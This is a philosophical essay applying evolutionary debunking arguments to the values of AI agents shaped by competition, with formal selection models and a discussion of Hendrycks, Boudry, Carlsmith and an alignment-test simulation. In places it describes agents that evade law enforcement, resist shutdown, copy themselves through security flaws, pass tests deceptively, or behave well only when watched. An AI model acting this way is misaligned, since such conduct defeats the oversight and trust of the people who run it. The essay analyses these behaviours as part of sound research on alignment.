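# Evolutionary debunking arguments and the values of competing AI agents

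## What is an evolutionary debunking argument, and how could it apply to AI agents?

An evolutionary debunking argument concludes that a belief about value is unjustified because of how it evolved. Philosophers usually apply the argument to moral beliefs, such as the beliefs that parents ought to care for their children and that favours deserve a return. Natural selection may have favoured these beliefs because ancestors who held them left more offspring than those who did not. If selection would have produced the beliefs whether or not they were true, then people's holding them is no reason to think they are true. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce gave the argument its best-known modern forms in 2006, and philosophers still disagree about whether it succeeds.

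Street and Joyce wrote about humans, but selection can also happen without genes. Developers can copy a software agent, alter the copy and run both. If some agents leave more copies than others and pass their values on, later agents may hold certain values because those values helped earlier agents spread. The debunker's question about human morality then applies to the agents' values too.

### The two premises

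Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out a schema that fits the whole family:

1. Causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth about p.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane calls a process "off track" when it produces beliefs in a way that doesn't depend on whether they are true. The clearest example is flipping a coin to decide what to believe. A predictable process can also be off track. If a doting mother would admire her son's conduct whatever he did, her belief that he behaved well depends no more on how he behaved than a coin flip would.

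The evolutionary version replaces X with natural selection. Levy and Levy (2020) give the reasoning behind the second premise in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. An organism that believes it should return favours, avoid incest and look after its young will be more strongly motivated to do those things, and will tend to leave more descendants. This benefit comes from the behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true. By contrast, an animal that sees a cliff edge in the wrong place can fall off, so an explanation of why eyes evolved has to mention that they are roughly accurate. Kahane accepts this contrast, which allows the argument to threaten beliefs about value without threatening every belief humans have.

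If an evolutionary debunking argument succeeds, it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Philosophers call information that does this an undercutting defeater. Suppose you look at a clock, come to believe that it is three, and then learn that the clock stopped yesterday. It may still be three, but you have lost your reason for thinking so and gained no reason to think it is some other time. (Joyce's own illustration is a pill that implants a belief.) Similarly, an evolutionary debunking argument against the belief that cruelty is wrong would not show that cruelty is permissible. Someone who accepted the argument would have no view on the question until they found some other support for one.

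The causal premise is hard to satisfy, because the cause must explain a belief so completely that good reasons had no part in it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease did set Marx thinking, that would not discredit his views, since he might have gone on to find good reasons for them. An AI agent could likewise inherit a value through competition and afterwards find an argument for it. But such arguments help only so far, because many evaluative beliefs rest in the end on intuition. It is hard to say, for example, what deeper principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. If selection produced the intuition, even careful reasoning from it is open to the same objection.

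The causal premise is open to doubt even for humans. Joyce's version depends on a distinct moral sense that evolved to keep people cooperating when cheating was tempting. Levy and Levy reviewed the evidence that all children distinguish moral rules from conventions at an early age and found it weak. Some studies put the distinction as late as the late teens, and Brazilians condemned as immoral some private sexual acts that Americans called only unconventional. Many of the acts that people moralise also have little to do with cooperation. Kahane's answer to worries of this kind is that the debunker need not have the right evolutionary story, so long as some such story is likely to be true. That seems logically fair, but it means the argument about humans relies on an evolutionary history that nobody has worked out.

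### Moral realism, and how far the argument reaches

Moral realism is the view that some moral or evaluative truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, slavery would have been wrong even if every human had approved of it. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Constructivists are anti-realists who think there are evaluative truths, but that these depend on what follows from the valuer's own standpoint.

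Kahane argues that debunking arguments assume realism, because the complaint that selection didn't aim at the truth makes sense only if there is an independent truth for beliefs to match. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this to table manners. Nobody thinks the odd history of table manners shows that people are wrong about them, because people's attitudes settle what good manners are. This is why Street could use the argument against realism itself, while Joyce, who thinks people who make moral claims are trying to describe independent facts, became a sceptic about morality.

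Debunking arguments also differ in scope. A local argument targets only one group of beliefs, as in Joshua Greene and Peter Singer's work on trolley cases. Most people think it acceptable to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a person in front of it to save the five. Greene thinks these judgments differ because humans evolved a strong revulsion to violence at close quarters, which is ancient, but not to killing by pulling a lever, which is too recent. Singer concludes that the difference between the two cases has no moral importance.

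A global argument challenges all the beliefs in a domain at once. Joyce's argument covers every moral belief because, he argues, the best account of how the human moral sense evolved doesn't require that anything really was right or wrong. Darwin had already imagined how evolution might have led to different moral beliefs. If humans had evolved to live like hive bees, he suggested, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Street's argument, which poses a dilemma for realists, covers all evaluative beliefs, moral or not.

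Local debunkers have trouble limiting their arguments to the values they want to debunk. Greene suggests that only an accident of evolution leaves people unmoved by the suffering of distant children, and takes this as a reason to care about them more. Kahane replies that the same evolutionary history explains why people care about nearby children, so one could just as well conclude that they should care about neither. This problem also arises with AI agents. Suppose competition produces power-valuing agents, which want growth, resources or influence for their own sake, and also produces agents that value helping others. An observer who dismisses the love of power as a by-product of competition would then have the same reason to dismiss the helpfulness.

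### How software agents could undergo selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions is specific to biology, and Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet all three.

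Variation among AI agents is easy to establish. They already differ in their goals, their models of the world and their skill at planning, and a bank, an army and a hospital will want different agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists ways new variants can arise, including rewriting an agent's instructions, training it further, merging two models and letting it modify itself.

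Hendrycks points out that inheritance requires only that each version resemble the last, which can happen through exact copying, imitation, or training a new model on an old model's data. For Rana and Singh, the heritable material includes prompts, stored memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model). A value could be passed on by any of these routes, for example in a written instruction or in the parameters themselves.

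Differential copying means that some agents are copied more than others, for whatever reason. For example, customers may buy more of one product, a rival firm may imitate it, or developers may base their next model on one that scored well on a test. An agent's fitness is the rate at which it is copied compared with its rivals. Hendrycks notes that being useful raises an agent's fitness, and so does merely seeming useful.

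The arithmetic is short. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population made up of lineages that grow at different rates. In a stripped-down version, let $q_t$ be the share of agents in generation $t$ that hold some value, and suppose that holders multiply by $w_1$ in each generation and everyone else by $w_2$. Then

$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}.$$

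Suppose holders of the value begin as 1 per cent of the population and leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. They are a majority after 49 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100. The equation has no term for whether the value is correct. Correctness could make a difference only by raising $w_1$, that is, if having true values helped an agent to get copied. A realist who claims that competition favours true values has to explain how having them would help.

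Parts of this process already exist. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Unlike organisms in Darwinian evolution, agents in such systems can pass on what they have learned and search deliberately for improvements instead of relying on chance mutations. Neither difference gives moral truth a role in the process. In Lo and Zhao's model, when the test that agents use to judge variants has the wrong target, generating more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour faster.

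It matters a good deal who sets the criteria for selection. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks present systems are firmly of the breeder kind, and calls the process "domesticated evolution" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even human-run breeding can go wrong, since people can test only how a complex system behaves, and their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

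The debunking argument draws the distinction slightly differently, by whether moral judgement affects which agents spread. If humans copy only the agents whose conduct they judge to be decent, the process is only as reliable as their moral judgement. The epistemic premise is easiest to defend where moral judgement has no such effect.

### An evolutionary future

Selection among agents would matter most if it determined the direction of the world. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win territory from foragers when they fought. But early farmers were more malnourished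 and diseased than foragers. Nearly everyone became a farmer over thousands of years, without humanity ever deciding on it.

Assadi's case closest to this topic involves digital minds that have become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers. They are easy to copy and modify. Under uncontrolled competition, they might evolve to focus better, enjoy their work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly, and their goals might drift along the way. If the competition later stops and someone gets to choose the future, competition will already have changed the chooser's values.

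Assadi names three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that groups can safely ignore their rivals. Advanced AI itself might help, because software can guard against copying errors and owners can reset a system whose goals have drifted.

Assadi does not define an evolutionary future as a bad one. It "need not be a future that is unworthy of being chosen", and Assadi leaves how good or bad it would be to later work. But Assadi insists that fitness and moral desirability are different properties. They may well be related, since the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, but it would be strange to assume without argument that they match perfectly. One awkward consequence is that the inhabitants of an evolutionary future might judge it excellent by standards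 given to them by the same competition that produced it.

### Two questions about AI descendants

Very little writing applies debunking arguments to values of this kind, and there may be no published work that does exactly this. Dale and Saad found in 2024 that the literature on aligning AI with human values had not discussed debunking arguments at all, but their concern was whether *human* values are fit for AI systems to follow. Sekatskaya (2026) comes closer in *Against Coercion*. She considers AI systems that inherit something like a human moral sense from earlier models, or that arrive at cooperative norms on their own because such norms are stable, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. She cites Joyce and mentions the dispute over whether the human moral sense tracks anything real, but she does not extend that dispute to the AI systems. For her purposes,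 it is enough that agents who need to cooperate would accept the norms as true, which is where a debunker would object.

AI descendants are later agents that inherit their values, with changes, from earlier ones. The question of whether they are themselves justified in their values arises only if they have evaluative beliefs, such as the belief that growth is good. An agent that gathers resources without taking any view about whether it should has no belief to debunk. Kahane allows that, on some theories of justification, a believer who doesn't know that a belief came from an off-track process may still be justified in holding it, but not after learning where it came from. AI descendants may find this out quite easily if developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, model merges and reward models, as Rana and Singh want. An agent with access to such records could trace the history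 of its own values in a way that no human can, and might be able to use them to check the causal premise, which is so speculative for humans.

Whether human observers should treat those values as evidence about what is good is a separate question. If a billion capable agents all hold that cooperation is good, but all descend from one commercially successful ancestor, their agreement is closer to the testimony of one witness than to that of a billion. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit on the parallel human case: when evolution explains why everyone shares an attitude, everyone would share it even if it were unjustified, so the fact that they share it is no evidence in its favour.

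Whether an agent is justified in its values and whether humans should defer to it can have different answers. On some theories, an agent that knows nothing about its origins may be justified in its values, while the humans who bred it have no reason to defer to it. An agent may also have found a sound argument for its values that no human can follow, so that it is justified but humans cannot tell. Trusting agents as moral guides also differs from relying on them to behave well, since an agent whose belief in cooperation has lost its justification may still cooperate.

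## Would competition shape what AI agents value, and would cooperative values survive it?

Debunking the values of AI descendants requires showing that the agents hold those values because the values helped earlier agents spread. This causal premise is about the remote past when applied to humans, but for AI agents it is mostly a forecast, and it could turn out wrong in two ways. People might keep control over which agents multiply and choose them for their own reasons, or competition might reward only skill, regardless of what the agents want.

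The forecast also matters because it concerns which values will remain to be debated. If competition eliminates cooperative agents, nobody will need to ask whether those agents' values are justified.

### Why selection might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet the conditions for natural selection, and he thinks that selection will make them selfish. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Male lions are selfish in this sense, although they know nothing about genes. They often kill cubs that rivals have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made male lions kind to all cubs would not last long.

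In his examples for AI, competition favors selfish agents even though nobody sets out to build them. The main example concerns constraints. One company tells its agent to make money without breaking the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent may hardly ever commit a crime, but it can do everything the first agent can do and a few things more, so on average it does better and other firms imitate it. Similarly, people eventually turn off an agent that is easy to turn off, but keep one that has become entangled in a firm's daily operations.

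Animals and humans cooperate, and Hendrycks considers whether the standard explanations for this would also apply to AI agents. Reciprocity works while each side has something the other wants. He thinks people will have little to offer once AI agents are far more capable than they are, and he compares their position to that of ravens, with whom humans rarely trade favours. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and an AI agent's relatives are other AI agents. Group selection favours groups whose members help one another, but a group of AI agents that also helped humans would lose to a group that didn't. Group selection also tends to make groups vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

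Some people hope that sufficiently intelligent agents would work out what is right. Hendrycks wouldn't bet on this, because there would have to be moral truths that reason can discover, AI agents would have to act on them, and the results would have to be good for humans. A utilitarian AI might conclude, for example, that the space and energy humans use would produce more pleasure if they went to digital minds.

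These arguments are about how AI agents will treat *humans*. Hendrycks is fairly optimistic about how the agents will treat one another. He expects reciprocity, kinship and group loyalty to work among them, which is part of his worry. So even if he is right, cooperative values could survive among the agents without benefiting humans.

He also describes a bleaker possibility, which he calls fitness convergence. Agents that can edit their own code can edit their values, and some might come to value their own spread directly. If caring about beauty or friendship takes effort away from spreading, agents that care only about spreading will outcompete the rest, and every other value will disappear. That would give debunkers a very clear case. But the scenario assumes that agents that value spreading for its own sake will spread faster than agents that pursue it as a means to something else, which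 isn't obvious.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI agents meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they object that dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no one is choosing.

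Biologists usually count a population as domesticated when humans control its reproduction, as humans still do with AI systems. Boudry and Friederich say this doesn't make the systems safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction. Domestication removes the general reason to expect selfishness, but the outcome still depends on what the breeders want.

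Competition between the breeders need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and regulators and courts punish them. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand neural networks much less well than aeroplanes. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but one of their own examples weakens their reply, since such breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes.

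Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry about how closely AI development resembles animal breeding. Their central objection, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports it in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that breeders selected for traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than humans and are no harder to control than before. This reply is weak by his own standards, because he and Friederich describe a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to build systems that do have such a conception, because those systems will be more powerful. Chess programs show that skill can grow without a wish to escape, but they are much weaker evidence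 about agents that understand their own situation.

Another objection is that no one controls the selection. When developers publish a model for anyone to modify, thousands of users, hobbyists and criminals select among the variants, and some of them will want agents that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, as it was for medieval farmers, who had no central plan either. Breeders' tastes also differ, which makes it less likely that all lineages will converge on one selfish type. If someone designs an agent to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, much as it does with cigarettes.

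That may be the right way to assign blame, but it doesn't help much against a debunking argument. Suppose marketers keep whichever agents hold customers longest, and after many rounds the surviving agents value human attention for its own sake. Even though humans controlled every step, the agents have this value because it held customers. Domestication undermines the prediction that AI agents will become selfish, but it undermines the causal premise only if moral judgement guides the breeding.

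### Agents that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They say such systems could "go feral", as animals do when they escape human control and choose their own mates. If this went on for many generations, they would expect agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off, which they call a grave danger.

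Tierra, an artificial world that Müller and colleagues and Boudry all discuss, is a small example of blind selection in software. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human chooses the winners. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of those parasites. The programs are too simple to value anything, but the exploitation arose without anyone designing it. Boudry contrasts Tierra with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting system described earlier, whose agents leave descendants according to how well they do on two human-made sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. That process selects for fixing bugs, and there is no particular reason for it to favour one final goal over another.

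Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to going feral. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines without authorisation. They don't attribute this behaviour to evolution, but they think it makes evolution possible. Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. Attempts to wipe them out would then favour the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race in which well-behaved AI systems hunt the feral ones and neither side wins a final victory.

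In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that present systems lack the drives of an evolved creature, which persist from one situation to the next and serve its survival. A language model, he says, has only the narrow goals that people have programmed into it, and does nothing until someone prompts it. This describes a chatbot better than an agent that takes hundreds of steps between human instructions. But Boudry is right that a model trained on human writing may behave deceptively because it imitates deceptive humans, not because it descends from models that succeeded by deceiving. Finding an unpleasant trait in an AI system is therefore no evidence that competition produced it. To support the causal premise, an observer would need to show that deceptive models had left more descendants *because* they deceived.

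Selection need not be blind even without human breeders. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent agents would plan their own evolution, deciding which features to keep in their successors, and they ask why such agents would submit to trial and error. One possible answer is that no single agent gets to decide. Even if every lineage plans its successors carefully, those that plan for growth may crowd out the rest. Whether that happens depends on whether an agent's final goals affect how fast it grows.

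### A simulation of imperfect tests

A selfish agent that knew how its breeders selected agents might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that the agent must already be selfish to want to pretend, so pretending can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the worry about scheming agents, but bad traits can also pass a test by luck. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when they do.

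Each model in the simulation holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for how much good it actually does. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation, and children inherit their parents' beliefs. A belief's true value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test, $\rho$, which partly represents how good the testers are at recognising what is valuable. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

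A belief counts as deceptive if it scores above zero on the test but has a true value below zero. In the simplest version, before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$R=\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

That gives 25 per cent when the test is uninformative ($\rho=0$), about 10 per cent when $\rho=0.8$, and none when the test is perfect. Selection on an uninformative test raised the share from 25 per cent to about 35 per cent because it removes beliefs that look bad, and half of the beliefs that look good on such a test are harmful.

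The average true value of the final populations ranged from about zero with an uninformative test to 0.40 with a perfect one. Their average test scores stayed between roughly 0.39 and 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told the populations with high true value from those with almost none. Stricter selection made the populations settle faster but hardly changed where they ended up.

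Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral, and deceptive ones that look as good as the benign. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final populations were deceptive. The increase was not quite threefold, because the neutral cluster also supplied deceptive beliefs. A belief is classed as deceptive by its two numbers, whichever cluster it came from, and the neutral cluster is centred so close to zero that some of its beliefs qualify.

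When Eicher also let children acquire new beliefs at random (mutation), strict selection raised test scores from about 0.70 to 0.96, but true value stayed slightly below zero. Eicher then tried two ways to improve the tests. Redesigning the questions to catch common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Making the testers gradually better at recognising value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' scores fell. Combining both measures with mutation cut the share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12 without a significant loss in scores.

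In Eicher's simulation, the breeders' control over reproduction is not enough to ensure good beliefs. How good the surviving beliefs are depends mainly on how well the test picks out good ones, so bad beliefs can survive even without a schemer or a feral population. The simulation can't show that selection is indifferent to true value, because Eicher built that assumption into it. It also has no bearing on whether cooperation survives, because it includes no language models and its models never interact.

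### Would final goals make any difference?

The argument so far assumes that some values spread faster than others. There are serious reasons to doubt this, at least for agents that plan far ahead. Imagine two equally capable agents, one that wants to fill the universe with happiness and one that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, materials, computing power and security before they can do much of what they want. The happiness agent can therefore copy whatever the paperclip agent does until it is time to use what they have gathered. Paul Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can "steal" their rivals' strategies.

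If this is right, competition selects for competence but not for particular final goals. In the equation for differential copying, agents with either value would have the same growth rate, so $w_1/w_2=1$ and each value's share would stay constant. Hendrycks's fitness convergence would not happen either, because an agent that valued beauty could pursue its own spread as single-mindedly as an agent that valued nothing but spreading.

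In a 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the example of a security guard to distinguish work from the values it serves. Parents may hire a guard much stronger than they are to protect their children, and the guard's strength then serves the parents' concern for the children. Similarly, human labour could become uncompetitive while human values remained competitive, as long as capable AI agents worked on behalf of those values.

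This weakens the causal premise, but a debunker can still argue from chance. If two values are equally fit, their shares in a finite population still drift at random, and one of them can eventually take over by luck. In the simplest models, the probability that a value does so equals its initial share, so a value that 30 out of 100 agents hold has a 30 per cent chance of becoming universal. Selection would not explain its success, but luck tracks moral truth no better than selection does. Neither does a developer's arbitrary choice, if that is what set the value's starting share. To argue this way, the debunker would have to abandon the claim about competition and rely on chance and starting conditions instead.

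The assumption also tacitly requires that agents can postpone spending. Suppose two agents start equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent per generation, while the other spends part of its income on people who need help now and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 generations the first is almost six times as large as the second. An agent that cared only about the total amount of help it gave might well postpone its spending, but an agent that cared about these particular people could not, because they would be dead by the time it helped.

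### Power-valuing agents

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways. The exception that worries him most is an agent that values power itself, which he calls a locust. It has no use for resources beyond gaining power. Suppose an agent reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip agent would refuse, because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips, but the locust would lose nothing it values. Its rivals can't steal this strategy without destroying what they were competing for.

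A small advantage of this kind could matter if it compounded. If burning resources let power-valuing agents multiply 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else, then under the equation for differential copying they would grow from one agent in a million to a majority in 1,389 generations. Whether any such advantage exists depends partly on physics. Spacecraft might soon reach a maximum speed that extra fuel can't increase, or a settled galaxy might be easy to defend. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defenders will have the advantage in space, but he doesn't share their confidence.

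Carlsmith separates this problem from the familiar one in which competition makes everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have small arsenals and spend the money on something else, so they have a reason to agree to limits if they can enforce them. An agent that values power likes the arms race, so it has no reason to make such an agreement. The only remedies are to prevent such agents from arising or to keep them weak, and he finds the degree of control this might require frightening in itself.

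His other exceptions are more ordinary. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything, which is also Hendrycks's point about constraints. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, and adopting it would defeat a decent agent's purpose. Enemies can exploit an agent's commitment to protecting fragile humans. Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt. And an agent that never stops to consider whether it is making a terrible mistake, even by its own standards, may beat one that does.

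Indifference to changes in values, another item on his list, probably has the widest effect. Copying an agent exactly is easy, but improving it is harder, and an agent that cares what its successors value must check each new design before releasing it. An agent that accepts any powerful successor can skip this check. Competition would therefore favour some carelessness about values, whatever those values are. This effect is limited, because an agent whose successors have nothing in common with it has not passed on its carelessness either. The most successful lineages might be moderately careful, keeping some of their values for a long time while other values change and undergo selection.

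This suggests that the causal premise will hold for some values and fail for others. It looks fairly strong for the love of power, a willingness to break rules, and indifference to what one's successors care about, since each of these changes what an agent does while it is competing. It looks weak for a preference between happiness and paperclips that makes no difference until the competition is over. Helpful and cooperative values belong in the first group, because agents act on them all the time. We can also say more exactly when competition would favour them.

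### When does helping pay?

Biologists use Hamilton's rule to work out when natural selection favours help that reduces the helper's own reproduction. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose a share $q$ of the agents in a population value helping. In each generation, each of them gives up $c$ copies of itself so that another agent can make $b$ extra copies of its own. With probability $r$, the recipient is certain to value helping too; otherwise, it is a random member of the population. The chance that help reaches an agent that values helping is then $r+(1-r)q$.

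If agents make $w_0$ copies when there is no helping, holders and non-holders make

$$w_1=w_0-c+b\,[\,r+(1-r)q\,],\qquad w_2=w_0+b(1-r)q.$$

Subtracting gives

$$w_1-w_2=rb-c.$$

The value spreads if $rb$ is greater than $c$. This condition doesn't depend on the share $q$, so in this simple model it is the same whether the value is rare or common. With a benefit of $b=3$ and a cost of $c=1$, the value spreads if $r$ is greater than $1/3$.

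| Who receives the help | $r$ | Holders' advantage, $rb-c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only fellow holders, such as exact copies | 1 | +2 |
| Fellow holders half the time, beyond chance | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| Fellow holders a third of the time, beyond chance | 1/3 | 0 |
| Agents picked at random | 0 | −1 |

Agents that help their own copies easily meet the condition. If $w_0=10$, the helpers make 12 copies each while everyone else makes 10, and a value that 1 per cent of the population holds at the start has a majority after 26 generations. Software agents may meet the condition more easily than animals do, because they can check whether another agent is running the same code. The check does not have to be very accurate. While the value is rare, $r$ is roughly the proportion of recipients that hold it, so helpers would still come out ahead if six in ten recipients did not.

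Suppose the help goes to beings who can neither carry the value nor return the help, such as wild animals or humans with nothing left to trade. None of the benefit then reaches agents with the value, so helpers make 9 copies each while other agents make 10. A value that 99 per cent of agents hold at the start falls below half after 44 generations. Making the help more effective doesn't change this, since $b$ no longer appears in the sum.

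Whether helping benefits an agent depends on whether the recipient can return the favour. If the recipient returns a favour worth $b'$ copies with probability $p$, the agent gains on average when $pb'$ exceeds $c$, the number of copies it gives up by helping. A customer who renews a subscription returns the favour, and so does a developer who bases next year's agents on this year's most helpful one. If helping loses the agent 1 copy and the returned favour gains it 2, the favour has to be returned more than half the time. As in domestication, while humans decide which agents multiply, being good to humans helps an agent multiply. Hendrycks's worry and Boudry's reassurance are therefore less opposed than they look, because Boudry describes a world in which $p$ is high, and Hendrycks thinks $p$ will fall.

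In the formula, $r$ measures whether the recipient shares the *value*, and overall resemblance matters only as evidence of that. Two agents from different companies therefore count as kin if both value helping. A near-perfect copy of one of them doesn't count if someone has retrained it to take help and give none. Hendrycks talks about kinship more loosely, remarking that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI agents and inferring that kin selection won't make the agents kind to humans. Under the formula, a human who shares the value still doesn't count as kin, unless that person goes on to build or copy agents that have it.

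Broad benevolence is harder to sustain than cooperation among similar agents. Suppose an agent helps whoever needs it, and half its help goes to agents like itself and half to animals. With the same costs and benefits as before, it makes 10.5 copies, which is more than a selfish agent makes (10) but fewer than an agent that helps only its own kind (12). So cooperative values could do well under unsupervised competition, but the cooperation could still narrow with each generation until little of it reached anyone who couldn't give something back.

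Hamilton's rule explains helpful behaviour, which need not come from a belief that helping is good. An agent that values only paperclips would also help its copies, because they will make paperclips. Competition would explain why agents value cooperation for its own sake only if it favoured sincere cooperators over calculating ones. It might do so if agents can inspect one another's code, since an agent that cooperates only while it benefits is a riskier partner than one that would never consider defecting. If they can't, a calculating agent can behave just as well when watched and defect when it is safe, so sincerity gives no competitive advantage.

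## Does Street's Darwinian dilemma carry over to AI descendants?

Competition might produce AI descendants that believe they ought to keep agreements with other agents, even when they could safely break them. A debunker would ask whether the competition that produced this belief had any connection to its truth. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asked the same question about natural selection and human values, and argued that realists have no good answer. If they deny any connection between selection and evaluative truth, they have to accept that most human values are probably mistaken. If they accept one, they have to claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, which she considers bad science. Her solution is to give up realism.

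Some steps of this argument are easier to defend for software agents than for humans, and others are harder.

### Selection's influence on values

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what humans value. She points out that people in nearly every culture judge that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who treat us well. The opposite judgements are just as conceivable but would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, so it would be strong evidence against her premise if they were common. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

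Street admits that the biology is speculative, and the doubts Levy and Levy raise in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* apply to her hypotheses as well as Joyce's. Most of the relevant evolutionary history of AI agents hasn't happened yet, but a small model shows what it would involve.

Suppose an agent makes a series of deals with partners that keep their word. Each deal it keeps earns it enough to make 3 extra copies of itself. Breaking a deal earns it 5, but then nobody deals with it again. After each deal there is a probability $d$ that it will get the chance to make another. An agent that always keeps its agreements can expect

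$$3(1+d+d^2+\dots)=\frac{3}{1-d}$$

extra copies, while an agent that breaks its first agreement gets 5. Keeping agreements pays better if $d$ is greater than 0.4. So if agents meet repeatedly, or can look up one another's records, the belief that agreements are binding could spread. Among strangers who will never meet again, the opposite belief would do better.

Street's premise requires only that different inherited tendencies would have led to correspondingly different judgements, as in Darwin's example of the hive bees. We can't rerun human evolution to test this, but an experimenter could change $d$ and see what a population of software agents comes to believe.

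### What a copy inherits

Natural selection can act on a trait only if offspring inherit it. Street thinks it implausible that humans inherit full judgements, such as "one ought to help those who help you", through their genes. When people differ over such a judgement, culture and upbringing probably explain most of the difference. She suggests that our ancestors instead inherited "basic evaluative tendencies", which are unreflective feelings that a situation calls for some response. A bird, for example, may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks. These tendencies are much older than language, and humans later based their judgements on them. Selection therefore shaped the tendencies directly and the judgements only indirectly. People can still reject a tendency after thinking about it.

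Other debunkers, such as McKay (2023) in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, accept that selection favours predispositions to make certain judgements, which usually become beliefs only with the help of socialisation. McKay thinks biology still constrains these beliefs heavily enough to raise a debunking problem.

Copied software could inherit the whole judgement, including its wording and exceptions. The breeder's equation, which biologists use to predict the effects of selection, shows why this matters:

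$$R=h^2S.$$

Here $S$ is how far the parents' average exceeds the population's, $h^2$ is heritability (the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences), and $R$ is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose we score agents from 0 to 100 on how firmly they believe in keeping agreements, and the average score of those that reproduce is 10 points above the population's. If heritability is 0.2, the next generation's average rises by 2 points. If the agents copy themselves exactly, heritability is 1 and the average rises by the full 10 points.

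Some kinds of AI inheritance are less faithful. If a developer trains a new model from scratch but reuses the old written rule about agreements, they pass on only the words. The new model may apply the word "agreement" more narrowly than the old one did.

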